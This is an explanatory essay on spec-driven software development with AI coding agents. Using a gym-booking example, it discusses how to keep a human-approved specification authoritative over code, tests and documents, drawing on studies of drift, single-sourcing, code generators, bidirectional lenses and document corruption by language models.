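# Keeping a human-written specification authoritative when AI agents write the code and documents

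## What it means for a specification to have authority

A software specification is a text in which people state what a system must do and how to check that it does. For about five decades, software engineers have held that the specification should come before the code and govern it. They have also found this hard to sustain, because specifications take effort to write, go out of date as the system changes, and are hard to connect to the code that satisfies them. Since 2025 the idea has returned as spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the revival to coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and change software in a project with little human intervention. Coding agents can read ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate the specification into a formal language first.

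AI agents have made the lack of a specification more harmful. A developer types a few sentences into a chat, and the agent produces thousands of lines of code. When the session closes, the code remains but the sentences are lost, so colleagues cannot review what the developer asked for, and the next agent to work on the project cannot read it.

People who prompt an agent tend to keep the output and delete the prompt. In *The New Code*, a conference talk, Grove (2025), a member of OpenAI's alignment research staff, compared this habit to shredding source code and carefully putting the compiled binary under version control, when programmers normally keep the source and rebuild the binary as needed. Grove also described code as a lossy projection of what its makers wanted, because a reader of even good code has to guess at its purpose, much as someone who decompiles a binary can't recover the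 comments. Grove added that a text that recorded the purpose could be used to produce TypeScript, Rust, documentation, tutorials and even podcasts.

The comparison between prompts and source code is right about what people throw away, but keeping the prompt would not bring back the same program. A compiler follows fixed rules, whereas a model can generate different code from the same specification. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, saw the output vary when she generated code several times from one specification, which covered only a single file. On the Thoughtworks Technology Podcast in 2026, she gave the everyday example of a specification that leaves out the format of a customer number, so the model assumes a different format at every run. The code therefore contains decisions that nobody wrote down. As *The Specification Paradox* (2026) also argues, a prose specification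 lacks the guarantees of meaning that come with a formal one. Keeping the prompt would still preserve a standard for judging the next program.

### An example and some terms

The owner of a hypothetical service for booking gym classes has approved a one-page specification with twelve clauses. A clause is a single, separately identifiable statement. Clause 7 reads, "A member who cancels at least 24 hours ahead gets a full refund." Coding agents use the specification to produce four artifacts: the program, its tests, a help page about cancellations, and the email sent to members who cancel. An artifact is anything that people or agents produce from the specification. An acceptance criterion is a condition that someone can check to decide whether the system meets a clause. For clause 7, one criterion is that a member who cancels 25 hours ahead gets the whole price back.

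A specification usually sits alongside a plan and an instruction file. The plan sets out how to build the system. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the launch post for the Spec Kit toolkit, describes a process in which the agent drafts a specification of what users need and why, then a plan with the architecture and technology, then a list of small tasks. The developer checks each before going on. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains rules and facts that an agent receives at the start of every session. According to Böckeler, an instruction file is relevant to every session in the codebase, while a specification is relevant only to work that creates or changes the functionality it describes. For the booking service, "run the tests before you finish" belongs in the instruction file, the choice of payment provider in the plan, and the 24-hour requirement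 in the specification.

People commonly use the word "spec" much more loosely. On the podcast, Böckeler said it sometimes means a more elaborate prompt and sometimes fifty Markdown files (plain text with light formatting).

### Reading, editing and settling disputes

Someone who calls a document "the source of truth" may mean that people can read it, that they can change the system by editing it, or that they use it to settle disputes. A document can have one of these properties without the others.

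Clause 7 takes a few seconds to read, and the code that implements it might take an hour. But plain language alone does not make a text readable. When Böckeler tried Spec Kit on a modest-sized feature, it produced so many repetitive Markdown files that she would rather have reviewed the code. On the podcast, she said she doubted that anyone reads all of them.

Breslav (2026), in *What's next for CodeSpeak*, states that for tools like CodeSpeak, a text is a source of truth only if edits to it become changes in the system. Suppose the owner edits clause 7 to require 48 hours' notice for a refund instead of 24. If members who cancel a day ahead still get their money back a month later, the clause only described the system. But passing this test is not enough to give a text authority. A settings file containing the number 24 also passes. If someone types 42 there by mistake, the service will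 use it, and nothing in the file will show that the owner wanted a different number.

Breslav's second worry was that most users of his own product had agents generate the specification. He thought this defeated the purpose, because whatever a model can generate is derivative and people should keep it separate from what they intended. His objection holds when nobody reads the draft, but it seems too strict as a general rule. Some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues found that reading an agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided, and a person who corrects the draft accordingly has made a decision.

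Grove's main example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter users to an extreme degree after an update. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. That section hadn't prevented the failure, but because the flattery contradicted the published text, it was clearly a bug rather than a new design, and OpenAI rolled the update back. People can therefore use a specification to settle a dispute about how a system should behave, even when the specification has little effect on how the system behaves.

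A specification can have authority even though people are free to revise it, because until they do, it determines what counts as a fault. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) holds that when the code does not meet the specification, the team either fixes the code or revises the specification, and that the specification remains the authority either way. Suppose the booking program gives full refunds up to 12 hours before a class, which clause 7 does not allow. That is a fault until the owner changes the clause, even if the members love it. If the owner likes it too, the owner changes the clause first, and the tests, the help page and the email follow. Under this rule, nobody may leave the 12 hours in the program without changing the clause, and an agent may not rewrite the clause to match the program it has just written.

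A text with this standing is canonical, which means people treat it as the correct statement of what they intend when an artifact conflicts with it. When their intentions change, they update the text first.

This matters for human oversight because agents already produce more than their users will read. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that agents make "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it". To control such a system through a page of text, people need all three properties together. If they don't read the page, their approval is a formality; if editing it has no effect, they can't use it to correct the system; and without a rule for disputes, whatever the agent built becomes the intended behaviour after the fact. A person has to do the reading because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a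 single misunderstanding can end up in all three. The tests will still pass and the documents will still agree. If the agent took "24 hours ahead" to mean 24 hours after booking, only someone who knows what the gym wanted will notice.

### Three degrees of authority

Böckeler's 2025 article also introduced the usual terms for how far a team takes spec-driven development. She compared Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and the Tessl Framework, all presented as spec-driven, and found that they differed in how long the specification is kept and what people continue to edit.

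In spec-first work, people write the specification before the code, use it for that task, and then drop it. Afterwards, people and agents edit the code. If the gym's owner wants a 48-hour limit a year later, a developer writes a new description of that change and doesn't open the page with the twelve clauses, if it still exists.

In spec-anchored work, the developer keeps the specification after the code is written. To change the software, the developer edits a clause in the specification and has an agent derive the code change from it. People may also edit the code by hand, so someone has to keep the code and the specification consistent.

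With spec-as-source, people edit only the specification. Tessl used a comment in its code files to forbid editing them, and each file corresponded to one specification. A new refund limit therefore requires regeneration, which means producing the artifact again from the specification instead of editing the existing one.

Piskala ranks the three degrees by how much authority the specification has. He describes specification and code in spec-anchored work as equal partners, which is hard to reconcile with his own rule that the specification remains the authority. If the two are equal, there is no basis for deciding which to follow when they disagree. He also holds that spec-as-source rules out divergence, since regenerated code matches the text by construction. This is plausible for the established cases he cites, such as Simulink models that engineers turn into certified C code with a trusted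 generator, but not for a language model whose output varies from run to run. The degrees measure who edits what, which is not quite the same as authority. A specification has more authority in a spec-anchored team that always consults it first than in a team that regenerates everything from files nobody has read.

Few projects have reached spec-as-source. Böckeler said on the podcast that she sees most people working spec-first. Tessl, her one example of spec-as-source, paused its Framework in 2025 and turned to a registry of reusable skills for agents, according to the company profile that accompanies Debois's talk *Coding Agents Don't Scale Themselves. Neither Do Your Teams* (2026). Breslav's company is retiring its command-line tool, which worked from specification files, and plans to extract requirements from people's prompts instead. Böckeler had classed Spec Kit as spec-first, but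 GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* now advises a team to decide whether finished specifications become a fixed historical record, a contract that people maintain, or one of several documents that they reconcile with discoveries from the code.

A living spec is a single document that people keep up to date to describe what the system should do now. A change record is a specification for a single change, which people keep afterwards as history. Only a living spec can be canonical for the whole service. Anyone looking for the current refund rule in a folder of forty change records has to find every record that dealt with refunds and work out which came last.

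### Drift and decay

Agarwal and colleagues name two ways a specification and its code can diverge. Implementation drift occurs when an agent departs from the specification while implementing it. Spec decay occurs when someone changes the system without updating the specification.

An agent that reads clause 7 but builds a 12-hour limit has drifted. If the owner later asks for a 48-hour limit in a chat, and an agent builds it without anyone updating the page, clause 7 has decayed. In both cases the page and the program have different limits, and a check that compares them cannot show which one the owner wants.

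*The Specification Paradox* points out that conventional projects could tolerate outdated documents because everyone treated the code as the real description of the system. But agents take the text as an input. In *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), Grabowski writes that when agents change code without anyone updating the specification, and the tests still pass, later agents are "guided by a lie". At the gym, an agent tidying up the cancellation email would read clause 7 and promise members a refund at 24 hours, while the program refuses them one until 48.

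### Evidence from current practice

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who build or promote tools for it. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, used three sources to compare what the toolmakers prescribe with what practitioners do.

The researchers used three sources. They searched 23 Reddit communities and coded 154 highly ranked posts and comments, 99 of them relevant. They also interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight of these had built and released a tool, and the researchers treated their accounts as the prescribed view and compared them with the accounts of the thirteen users. Finally, they collected every file named spec.md or specs.md that they could find in public GitHub repositories in July 2026, which gave them 470,795 files in 73,030 repositories. They counted the 12,910 Kiro repositories separately because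 Kiro uses other file names.

Many of those repositories hold homework, copied templates or one-off experiments, so the researchers kept only those that used a recognisable tool and had an open-source licence, at least ten stars (GitHub's mark of popularity) and at least ten commits (saved changes) to their specifications. They also excluded archived repositories and copies of other projects. That left 266 repositories with 36,890 files.

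The growth is very recent. Of the specifications in the corpus, 99.7% first appeared in 2025 or later, and 92% in 2026. The researchers had removed files from before 2024, which flatters the first figure a little, but with those 6,705 files put back it would still be about 98%. The count of repositories is a poorer guide to serious use: 13,749 of them came from a single app generator, and only 923 of the 73,030 had a hundred stars or more. The three tools that developers adopted most widely also look very different before and after filtering. (OpenSpec, from the company Fission AI, keeps both living specs and change records.)

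| Tool | Repositories found | Repositories left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 12,497 | 13 |
| Spec Kit | 10,619 | 71 |
| OpenSpec | 8,926 | 165 |

Only 285 of Kiro's repositories had at least ten stars, so the fall in its row doesn't show mass abandonment. Still, of the 171 that also had a suitable licence, only 13 had at least ten commits to their specifications.

The interviews suggest that developers maintain specifications more often than Böckeler's impression would indicate. The researchers classified ten of the 21 interviewees as keeping a living spec, six as keeping an accumulating set of change records, and three as discarding specifications after use. But the interviewees were volunteers, probably more committed to the practice than most developers, and five of the ten who kept a living spec had built tools themselves. The repository sample is also skewed, since OpenSpec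 and Spec Kit account for 89% of its files. It contains only files that still existed in July 2026, so it misses teams that delete a specification after building from it. Agarwal and colleagues also stress that they found associations, not causes. Most interviewees thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate that gain from the improvement of the models over the same months.

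## Choosing what is derived from what

Before agents produce the gym's program, tests, help page and cancellation email, someone has to decide which text each one is derived from and what happens when a person edits one directly.

It is easy to pick the wrong origin by accident. Suppose an agent writes the help page from the program instead of clause 7. If the program has drifted to a 12-hour limit, the agent will promise refunds up to 12 hours ahead, and the page will match the program but contradict the owner. Tests written from the program carry the same risk, because they will confirm whatever it does. For clause 7 to be canonical, agents have to derive both the help page and the tests directly from it, even though the program is more precise.

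Suppose a support worker adds the sentence "Refunds take five working days" to the help page. Under one-way generation, people are not supposed to edit the page by hand, and the tool that generates it from the specification deletes the sentence on its next run. Under two-way synchronisation, a tool adds the sentence to the specification. If people and agents instead edit both texts separately and rely on checks to find contradictions, the sentence stays on the help page, and the checks flag it only if a clause in the specification gives a different number of days.

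Technical writers and programmers tried all of these long before coding agents existed, mostly with tools that copied or compiled text exactly.

### One source, several documents

Technical writers often need the same information in a manual, a help system and a PDF. *Moving from Single Sourcing to Reuse with XML DITA* (Fisher, 2003) distinguishes two ways to avoid duplicate work. Single sourcing means writing a passage once and publishing it in several formats for the same product and audience. Reuse means putting the passage, unchanged, into a different context, such as another product's manual. Fisher, a program director at IBM, reported that the company had single-sourced successfully for years. She thought reuse was much harder, and that few if any companies had fully managed it.

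She proposed DITA, the Darwin Information Typing Architecture, as the solution. It is an XML format for technical documents in which writers divide their material into topics. Each topic covers one subject, makes sense on its own, and belongs to one of three types (task, concept or reference). A help panel that mixes an introduction, a list of steps and a table therefore becomes three topics, which writers can recombine elsewhere. Each topic also carries metadata about its subject and its relations to other topics, so writers can find it and judge whether it fits.

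DITA also lets writers reuse text as short as a phrase. A writer gives an element a "conref" attribute containing the address of another element. According to OASIS's *@conref attribute* (2015), part of the official DITA standard, the publishing software ignores the element's own content and inserts the content at that address. The gym could store the phrase "24 hours" in one file and have the help page and the email both refer to it. When the owner changes the stored phrase to "48 hours", both documents will show the new limit the next time someone publishes them. Because generation is one-way, if a writer types "12 hours" into the email's placeholder, the published email will still show the stored phrase.

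Programmers use a related method to produce reference manuals. Javadoc, the standard tool for Java, combines specially marked comments in the code with the names, parameters and types of the functions they describe. The names and types in the manual match the code because Javadoc takes them from it, but the comments can become outdated when a programmer changes a function without updating them. The method also does not prevent programmers from copying text between comments, and someone then has to remember to update every copy when the facts change. *Detecting Near Duplicates in Software Documentation* (2017) describes earlier work by Nosál and Porubän, who ran a copy-and-paste detector on the comments in a set of open-source projects and found a considerable number of duplicated passages.

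Donald Knuth's literate programming, from the 1980s, puts the explanation and the code in a single file, in whatever order suits a human reader. A tool called "tangle" extracts the code and rearranges it for the compiler, and another called "weave" produces a typeset document. People edit the source file and leave both outputs alone. Generating the code this way loses nothing, because the author has already written every line of the program in the source. Knuth's source was therefore longer than the program. The gym's specification is only one page, so most of what the program needs must come from elsewhere.

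### What single-sourcing achieved

Most of the evidence on single sourcing comes from users' own reports. In *Single Sourcing and Content Management*, Dayton and Hopper (2010) invited a random sample of 1,000 members of the Society for Technical Communication to take a survey in May 2008, and 276 completed it. Half of them (137) used single sourcing, a content management system, or both. These users' most common reasons for adopting their system were standardisation and consistency (73%), faster development (57%) and lower costs (56%).

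However, 72 of the 137 users reported significant downsides. The most common complaints were slower or more awkward production and extra work for writers, closely followed by a difficult transition. Twenty-four of the 276 respondents had been in a group that tried to adopt such a system and failed. A single source also passes on mistakes as well as corrections to the documents derived from it. One user's group had moved its old documents into the new system without correcting them and "ended up with a big database with bad information".

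The savings should be clearest in translation, since a sentence stored once needs only one translation per language. Of the respondents who combined single sourcing with content management, 29% translated into ten or more languages, compared with 7% of those who used neither. This suggests that the method attracts those who translate into many languages, but it doesn't measure how much they saved. OASIS's *Using XLIFF to Translate DITA Projects* states that reuse can lower translation costs with careful planning, but that nobody can predict by how much.

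Translation also makes people reluctant to change the source. In *Localization 2022 Member Benchmark Survey Results*, Stevens (2023), who directs an association for managers of technical documentation, reported how translation costs affected members' decisions to update content. Only one of the four possible answers was to keep making improvements regardless of translation, and no answer drew more than 38% of respondents, so at least 62% held back some updates. Stevens did not give the number of respondents, and the association's members are unlikely to be typical. Still, every additional artifact adds to the work of changing the source, unless producing it again takes almost no work. Agents greatly reduce the work of production, but somebody still has to check the result.

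The wider literature contains little measurement. *Component Content Management and Quality of Information Products for Global Audiences* (Batova, 2014) reviewed 60 publications on how writing in reusable pieces affects translated documents, and only ten came from peer-reviewed sources. Claims of better consistency and lower costs came largely from consultants' books and the trade press. Academic authors paid more attention to the problems, and one described such systems as an "enormous incentive to not improve phrasings". *Lost in Content Management* (Batova, 2019) still described a method that was meant to lower costs and raise quality but made quality in translation harder to achieve. The case for a single source is plausible because it removes copies that people would otherwise forget, but neither survey counted the errors it prevented.

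### When a reused passage is wrong in its new place

A passage that is correct in its original context can become false when it is reused elsewhere. Suppose the gym's help page has the sentence "You will get a full refund" under the heading "Cancelling at least 24 hours ahead". An email template reuses the sentence word for word but omits the heading, and the email goes to everyone who cancels. A member who cancelled an hour before the class is then wrongly promised a full refund, because the condition was only in the heading.

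Fisher traced this failure to the way people write. Someone writing a book assumes that the reader has seen the previous paragraph, and someone writing a help panel assumes that the reader has just clicked on a particular field. Someone writing for reuse doesn't know what the reader has already seen or which task the reader is trying to finish.

DITA software can check only part of this. Fluid Topics' *Content inclusion (conref)* explains that the software compares the structural rules of the two documents and must refuse a reference that could break them. OASIS (2015) also describes rules that help keep a document valid after the software has inserted the content. These rules might stop a writer from placing a table inside a heading, but they would not catch the false promise in the email, because that sentence breaks no structural rule.

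Small fragments are also hard to translate. Translators in Batova's review sometimes received single words or phrases without the surrounding text and had to guess how they would appear. In many languages, a phrase changes form with its grammatical role. "One month" in German may be "ein Monat", "einen Monat" or "einem Monat", so a stored translation that is right in one sentence may be ungrammatical in another. The recommended remedies were to reuse only grammatically complete units and to show translators the assembled document.

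This favours specification clauses that contain their own conditions. "A member who cancels at least 24 hours ahead gets a full refund" stays true when it moves to another page because it includes the condition that "Full refund" leaves out. Unlike a conref, a language model can also adapt the grammar to the new context, or detect that the email needs a different sentence for late cancellations. But because it can change the wording, it can also change the meaning.

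### What happens without a single source

Despite its difficulties, single-sourcing looks better than the usual alternative of writing each document separately and hoping that people keep it up to date. Lethbridge, Singer and Forward (2003) concluded from three studies of how software engineers use and update documentation that engineers do not update most of it consistently. They followed one engineer for 14 weeks, shadowed nine others for an hour each, collected company-wide statistics on tool use, and ran a 50-question survey.

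They also concluded that out-of-date documentation might remain useful. An old description of how the booking program is divided into parts may be a good guide for years, even if half of its details are wrong, because an experienced engineer will take the general picture from it and look up the details in the code. But anyone who relies on an old refund limit will give a member the wrong answer. Keeping text current therefore matters most for exact values and rules, which are also the easiest to store once and copy mechanically.

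Lethbridge and colleagues recommended documentation strategies simple enough that engineers will maintain them. They were writing when people did the updating. Agents can now do much of that work, but an agent asked to update a document to match the code will record the code's faults too, unless somebody has decided that the document has authority over the code.

### Generators, and the code people add by hand

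Model-driven engineering applied one-way generation to whole programs. Engineers described a system in a model, using diagrams or a small language invented for the purpose, and a generator turned the model into code. Böckeler, who worked on several such projects early in her career, recalls models that described an application's screens, including the data fields on each screen, the features it inherited from other screens, and how users moved between them. The generator filled in code templates from these descriptions and produced the same code every time it ran on the same model.

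The trouble starts when the program needs something the model cannot express. For example, the gym might generate its refund code from a model with two fields, a time limit and a percentage. If the payment provider rejects refunds below 50 cents, a programmer might add three lines to the generated file to handle them. The generator would erase those lines the next time it ran.

Some generators put a "do not edit" comment at the top of each file, and programmers kept their own additions in separate files that worked with the generated ones. Others used protected regions, which are parts of a generated file between two comments that carry an identifier. Before overwriting the file, the generator saves the text between these comments, then inserts it between the matching comments in the new version. The programmer's three lines survive as long as the identifier does. If somebody renames or deletes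 the corresponding part of the model, the generator has no place to put them. Even when the mechanism works, someone who reads only the model will not learn that the program treats small refunds differently.

One-way generation lasted where the source contained everything the generated part needed. Piskala gives two examples. The first is OpenAPI, a format for describing the requests a web service accepts and the responses it returns. A tool can use such a description to generate client code and a matching server stub, which is the skeleton of a program that receives the requests. The stub doesn't need to contain the rules for when a member deserves a refund, because a programmer writes that part separately. The second comes from the car industry, where engineers draw control algorithms in the Simulink modelling tool and test them by simulation before they generate the C code. Here the model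 does contain the behaviour, in enough detail for a computer to run it.

Business software offered fewer such opportunities. Böckeler's explanation is that model-driven development sat at an awkward level of abstraction and brought too much overhead and too many constraints. The refund rule shows how this could happen. The gym adds gift cards, then memberships that include a fixed number of classes, then a special rule for classes that the instructor cancels. Each exception needs either a new feature in the modelling language or more hand-written code outside the model. Engineers who always extend the language end up maintaining a programming language of their own, but if they always write code instead, the model covers less and less of what the program does.

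Language models remove much of this overhead because nobody has to build a generator. But Böckeler points out that strict modelling languages had tools that helped people keep their specifications valid, complete and consistent, and much of that help is lost with free prose. She wonders whether treating a prose specification as the source might combine the inflexibility of the old approach with the unpredictability of the new one. This is one practitioner's experience, but both successful examples support her concern, because each had a source that specified everything the generator needed, unlike a page of prose.

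### Carrying changes in both directions

Two-way synchronisation looks attractive when the program contains decisions that the specification lacks, because the tool can update the program without discarding them. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Nate Foster and colleagues worked out a theory of such tools, in which they called a well-behaved pair of translations a lens.

A lens connects a source s, which contains all the data, with a view v, which contains part of it. The function get extracts the view from the source. The function put takes an edited view together with the old source and produces an updated source. The two functions have to satisfy two laws:

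- put(get(s), s) = s
- get(put(v, s)) = v

In the gym example, the names are confusing because the "source" is the program, which is the fuller text, even though the clause has the authority. Let s be three facts about how the program handles refunds: the limit is 24 hours, the program uses the gym's local time, and the smallest refund is 50 cents. Clause 7 covers only the limit, so get(s) is 24.

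The first law applies when nobody has edited the clause. Putting 24 back into the program must leave the program exactly as it was, including its time zone and smallest refund. An agent that is asked to bring the program into line with an unchanged clause breaks this law if it also "tidies up" the code for small refunds.

The second law covers edits. If the owner changes the clause to 48 hours, put(48, s) yields a program with a limit of 48 hours, local time and a smallest refund of 50 cents. Extracting the limit from this program must give 48. Suppose the program checks the limit in two places, one for the website and one for the phone app, and an agent updates only the website. Extracting the limit then gives 48 hours for the website and 24 for the app, so the law fails.

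These laws also show why regeneration from a short specification loses information. The function put needs both the old program and the clause, but regeneration receives only the clause. Suppose two gyms have programs with a 24-hour limit, one using local time and the other using Greenwich time. Both programs give the same view, 24. To satisfy the first law, a generator that receives only this view would have to produce the first program for one gym and the second for the other, which it can't do because its input is the same for both. The time zone has to be in the specification, in some other file that the generator reads, or in old code that it is allowed to keep.

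Even a tool that obeys both laws can damage the program. For example, a version of put could switch the program to Greenwich time whenever the limit changes. It would satisfy the first law, which applies only when the limit stays the same, and the second, because get looks only at the limit. Theorists rule this out with an additional law, put(w, put(v, s)) = put(w, s), which means that a second edit must completely replace the first. If the owner changes 24 to 48 and then back to 24, the program should be what it was at the start. The faulty tool would restore the limit but leave the program on Greenwich time.

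Prose and code also fit the theory badly because its laws require exact equality, and a model that summarises the same program twice will rarely produce the same words. People would have to replace "equal" with "means the same", which no tool can decide in general. The specification and the program also each contain information that the other lacks. For example, clause 7 might record that the owner chose 24 hours because instructors need a day to fill an empty place, and no version of get can find that reason in the program.

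### How much text a two-way system needs

*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF, a system meant to keep a prose specification and a codebase equivalent. A language model describes every function in six fields, including its inputs and outputs, the other functions it calls, the data it changes and the errors it can raise. PROOF links these descriptions in the same pattern as the code. To change the software, a developer reviews and approves an edit to the relevant descriptions, and a model updates the code to match while PROOF keeps the specification up to date.

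The researchers tested whether the descriptions had captured the program by having a model rebuild the code from the descriptions alone. They ran the original project's tests on the result, then allowed two rounds of repairs in response to failures. For Flask, a Python tool for building websites, the rebuilt code passed 84.9% of the tests at first and 100% after the repairs. For the testing tool Pytest, it passed none at first and 96.8% after the repairs. A few errors in closely connected code can make every test fail, so the zero doesn't mean that every function was wrong.

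The researchers rebuilt Seaborn, a 29,224-line Python library for drawing charts, with PROOF and with three other systems that turn code into an intermediate description.

| System | Words in the description | Tests passed at first | Tests passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOF | 126,743 | 83.5% | 100% |
| EPAM | 237,889 | 0% | 59.6% |
| RepoAgent | 549,948 | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| RPG-Encoder | 18,206 | 3.5% | 38.9% |

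More words did not guarantee a better result, so the structure of PROOF's descriptions seems to matter. But the successful description contained more than four words for every line of code, which would fill about 500 pages at 250 words a page. The shortest description, at about 73 pages, led to the worst result after repairs. The researchers were testing their own system. Even the 500 pages did not supply everything, because test failures during the repairs also gave the model information about the original behaviour. A description that can replace the code is therefore very different from one that a gym owner can read in a few minutes.

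PROOF also shows how two-way synchronisation can quietly give authority to the code. It expects some drift after repeated updates, and measures it by having a model write a fresh specification from the current code, rebuilding the program from both the fresh specification and the existing one, and comparing how many tests each version passes. If the gap seems too large, the developer can replace the existing specification with the fresh one. This makes sense if the specification is meant to describe the program, but if it is meant to state what the owner wants, replacing it could erase the owner's decisions. For example, if an agent has built a 12-hour limit by mistake, the fresh specification will contain that limit instead of what the owner decided, and the measured drift will fall to zero.

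### Separate texts with checks between them

A team can keep the texts separate and test whether they agree, which avoids both regeneration and automatic changes to the specification. Piskala recommends this for most production systems. Tools such as Cucumber let people write examples in restricted English and run them as tests. For clause 7, an example might be: given a class at 18:00 tomorrow, when a member cancels at 17:00 today, then the member gets a full refund. If somebody changes the program to require 48 hours' notice, the test fails. For services with an OpenAPI description, tools such as Specmatic and Pact test whether the running service follows its contract.

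Piskala describes a financial company whose teams kept building services that did not fit together. After the company began requiring an agreed OpenAPI description before anyone wrote code, integration time fell by 75%. That figure comes from one company, and the teams also started discussing each other's plans earlier, which may have helped as much as the checks.

This arrangement preserves the decisions that are only in the code, because agents edit the existing program instead of regenerating it. The program can keep using local time even though no clause mentions it. However, the examples protect only the behavior they test. The test with 25 hours' notice would still pass if an agent relaxed the limit to 12 hours, so the team needs another example with just under 24 hours' notice.

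### When the generator rewrites the text

A conref copies the same characters every time, so the hundredth copy of the gym's help page published from an unchanged file is as accurate as the first. But a language model rewrites the text each time, so mistakes can accumulate if it starts each job from its previous output.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and programming. Each test gave a model an editing task and then a task that reversed it. For example, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file ordered by date. A perfect model would restore the original. The study chained ten such round trips (20 edits) and compared the final document with the original, using a scoring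 program written for each field. These programs ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kilograms of butter instead of 200 grams.

All 19 models damaged the documents. On average they lost about half of the content by this measure, while the best three lost about a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a score of 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. These three had scored between 94% and 97% after the first two edits, so a short trial would have made them look much safer. GPT 5.4 fell below 60% when the test was extended to 100 edits.

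Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the damage, and many other round trips left the document almost intact. Someone who checked only a few edits could easily miss the one that did the harm. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder to spot. For example, a missing clause 7 leaves a gap in the numbering, but a clause 7 with the wrong limit looks normal.

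The models preserved code much better than prose. Seventeen of the 19 kept Python files almost perfectly intact, and Python was the only field in which most models did so. The specification, the help page and the email are closer to the kinds of document that these models damaged, but teams tend to watch what agents do to the program.

The results probably exaggerate the danger to a one-page specification. The tests used difficult edits that reorganised whole documents, and the models found local changes easier. Length also mattered a great deal. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), compared with 59.9% at 10,000 tokens. A short specification is therefore safer for an agent to edit, as well as easier to read. Even so, a loss of nearly 9% would mean about one damaged clause in twelve if the damage were spread evenly.

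In the main experiment, the models wrote out complete documents. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which let them search for a phrase and replace only that. Scores fell by a further six points on average. The set-up was basic, though, and the models often still rewrote whole files. Newer models should also do better than these figures suggest, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

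Repeated rewriting remains a problem even with better models, at least in agents' own notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that condense their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles without notes. It was then given the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. With those notes, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 54%. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated revisions caused the drop.

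Newer models showed a similar pattern when they could manage their notes freely. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of puzzles without notes and reached 80% with them, but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then dropped to 48%, so its notes still helped, but less than before. The scores fell partly because the models removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. The same mistake would turn clause 7 into "A member who cancels gets a full refund."

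The comparison between one pass and many bears directly on how to arrange the gym's documents, although it involved lessons from puzzles rather than specifications, and an agent has more reason to condense its own notes than a page its owner has approved. An agent should write each new version of the help page from the specification, not from the previous help page. It should not write the email from the help page either, because any error in the page could then be copied into the email. The approved wording of the specification has to remain available, so that a later rewrite never becomes the only record of what the owner decided.

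The best arrangement therefore depends on the artifact. A script can copy the number 24 from clause 7 into the program's settings, the help page and the email without a model. An agent can write the sentences around that number on the help page and in the email, and nobody needs to edit them by hand. The program contains decisions that don't fit in a one-page specification, so it is better to keep it and change it in place, with tests derived from the clauses. An agent can propose a change to a particular clause of the specification but should never regenerate the whole page. The support worker's sentence about five working days then goes to the owner as a proposed thirteenth clause, and it returns to the help page if the owner accepts it.

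## Writing the specification and deciding how much it must say

When agents produce the program, tests, help page and email from a specification, they guess at whatever it leaves out. Clause 7, "A member who cancels at least 24 hours ahead gets a full refund", leaves at least three decisions open, although it looks complete.

Clause 7 doesn't specify which time zone applies. Suppose a member on holiday in Lisbon cancels a class that starts at 18:00 on Tuesday in Madrid. It is 17:30 on Monday in Lisbon and 18:30 in Madrid. A program that compares the phone's clock with the timetable calculates 24 and a half hours' notice and pays the refund, while a program that uses the gym's clock calculates 23 and a half and refuses it. The clause also has no rule for late cancellations, so the program could keep the whole price, return half of it or offer a credit. And if the instructor falls ill two hours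 before the class, no member has cancelled, so a program that follows the clause literally refunds no one.

The clause can be correct and still be incomplete. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes the same problem in the rules that computers follow to exchange messages. Every statement in such a specification may be correct, but if it omits a case that its own rules allow, two teams that build from it can handle that case in incompatible ways. At the gym, one agent might program a half refund for late cancellations while another writes on the help page that there is no refund.

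### Drafting a clause

A specification can start with a sentence or two on its purpose, such as "Members can change their plans without leaving instructors with empty places." Agents can use this to settle minor details, and readers can use it to judge whether a clause belongs in the specification.

The drafter then describes the required behaviour as someone outside the program would see it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests that these sentences should name only inputs, outputs and conditions. For clause 7, the input is a cancellation, the condition is how early it comes, and the output is a refund.

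Each clause also needs acceptance criteria, and a criterion is only useful if some program could fail it. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four "user stories" (short statements of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required the program "to handle edge cases gracefully". Nobody could test that without first deciding what the edge cases are and what the program should do in them.

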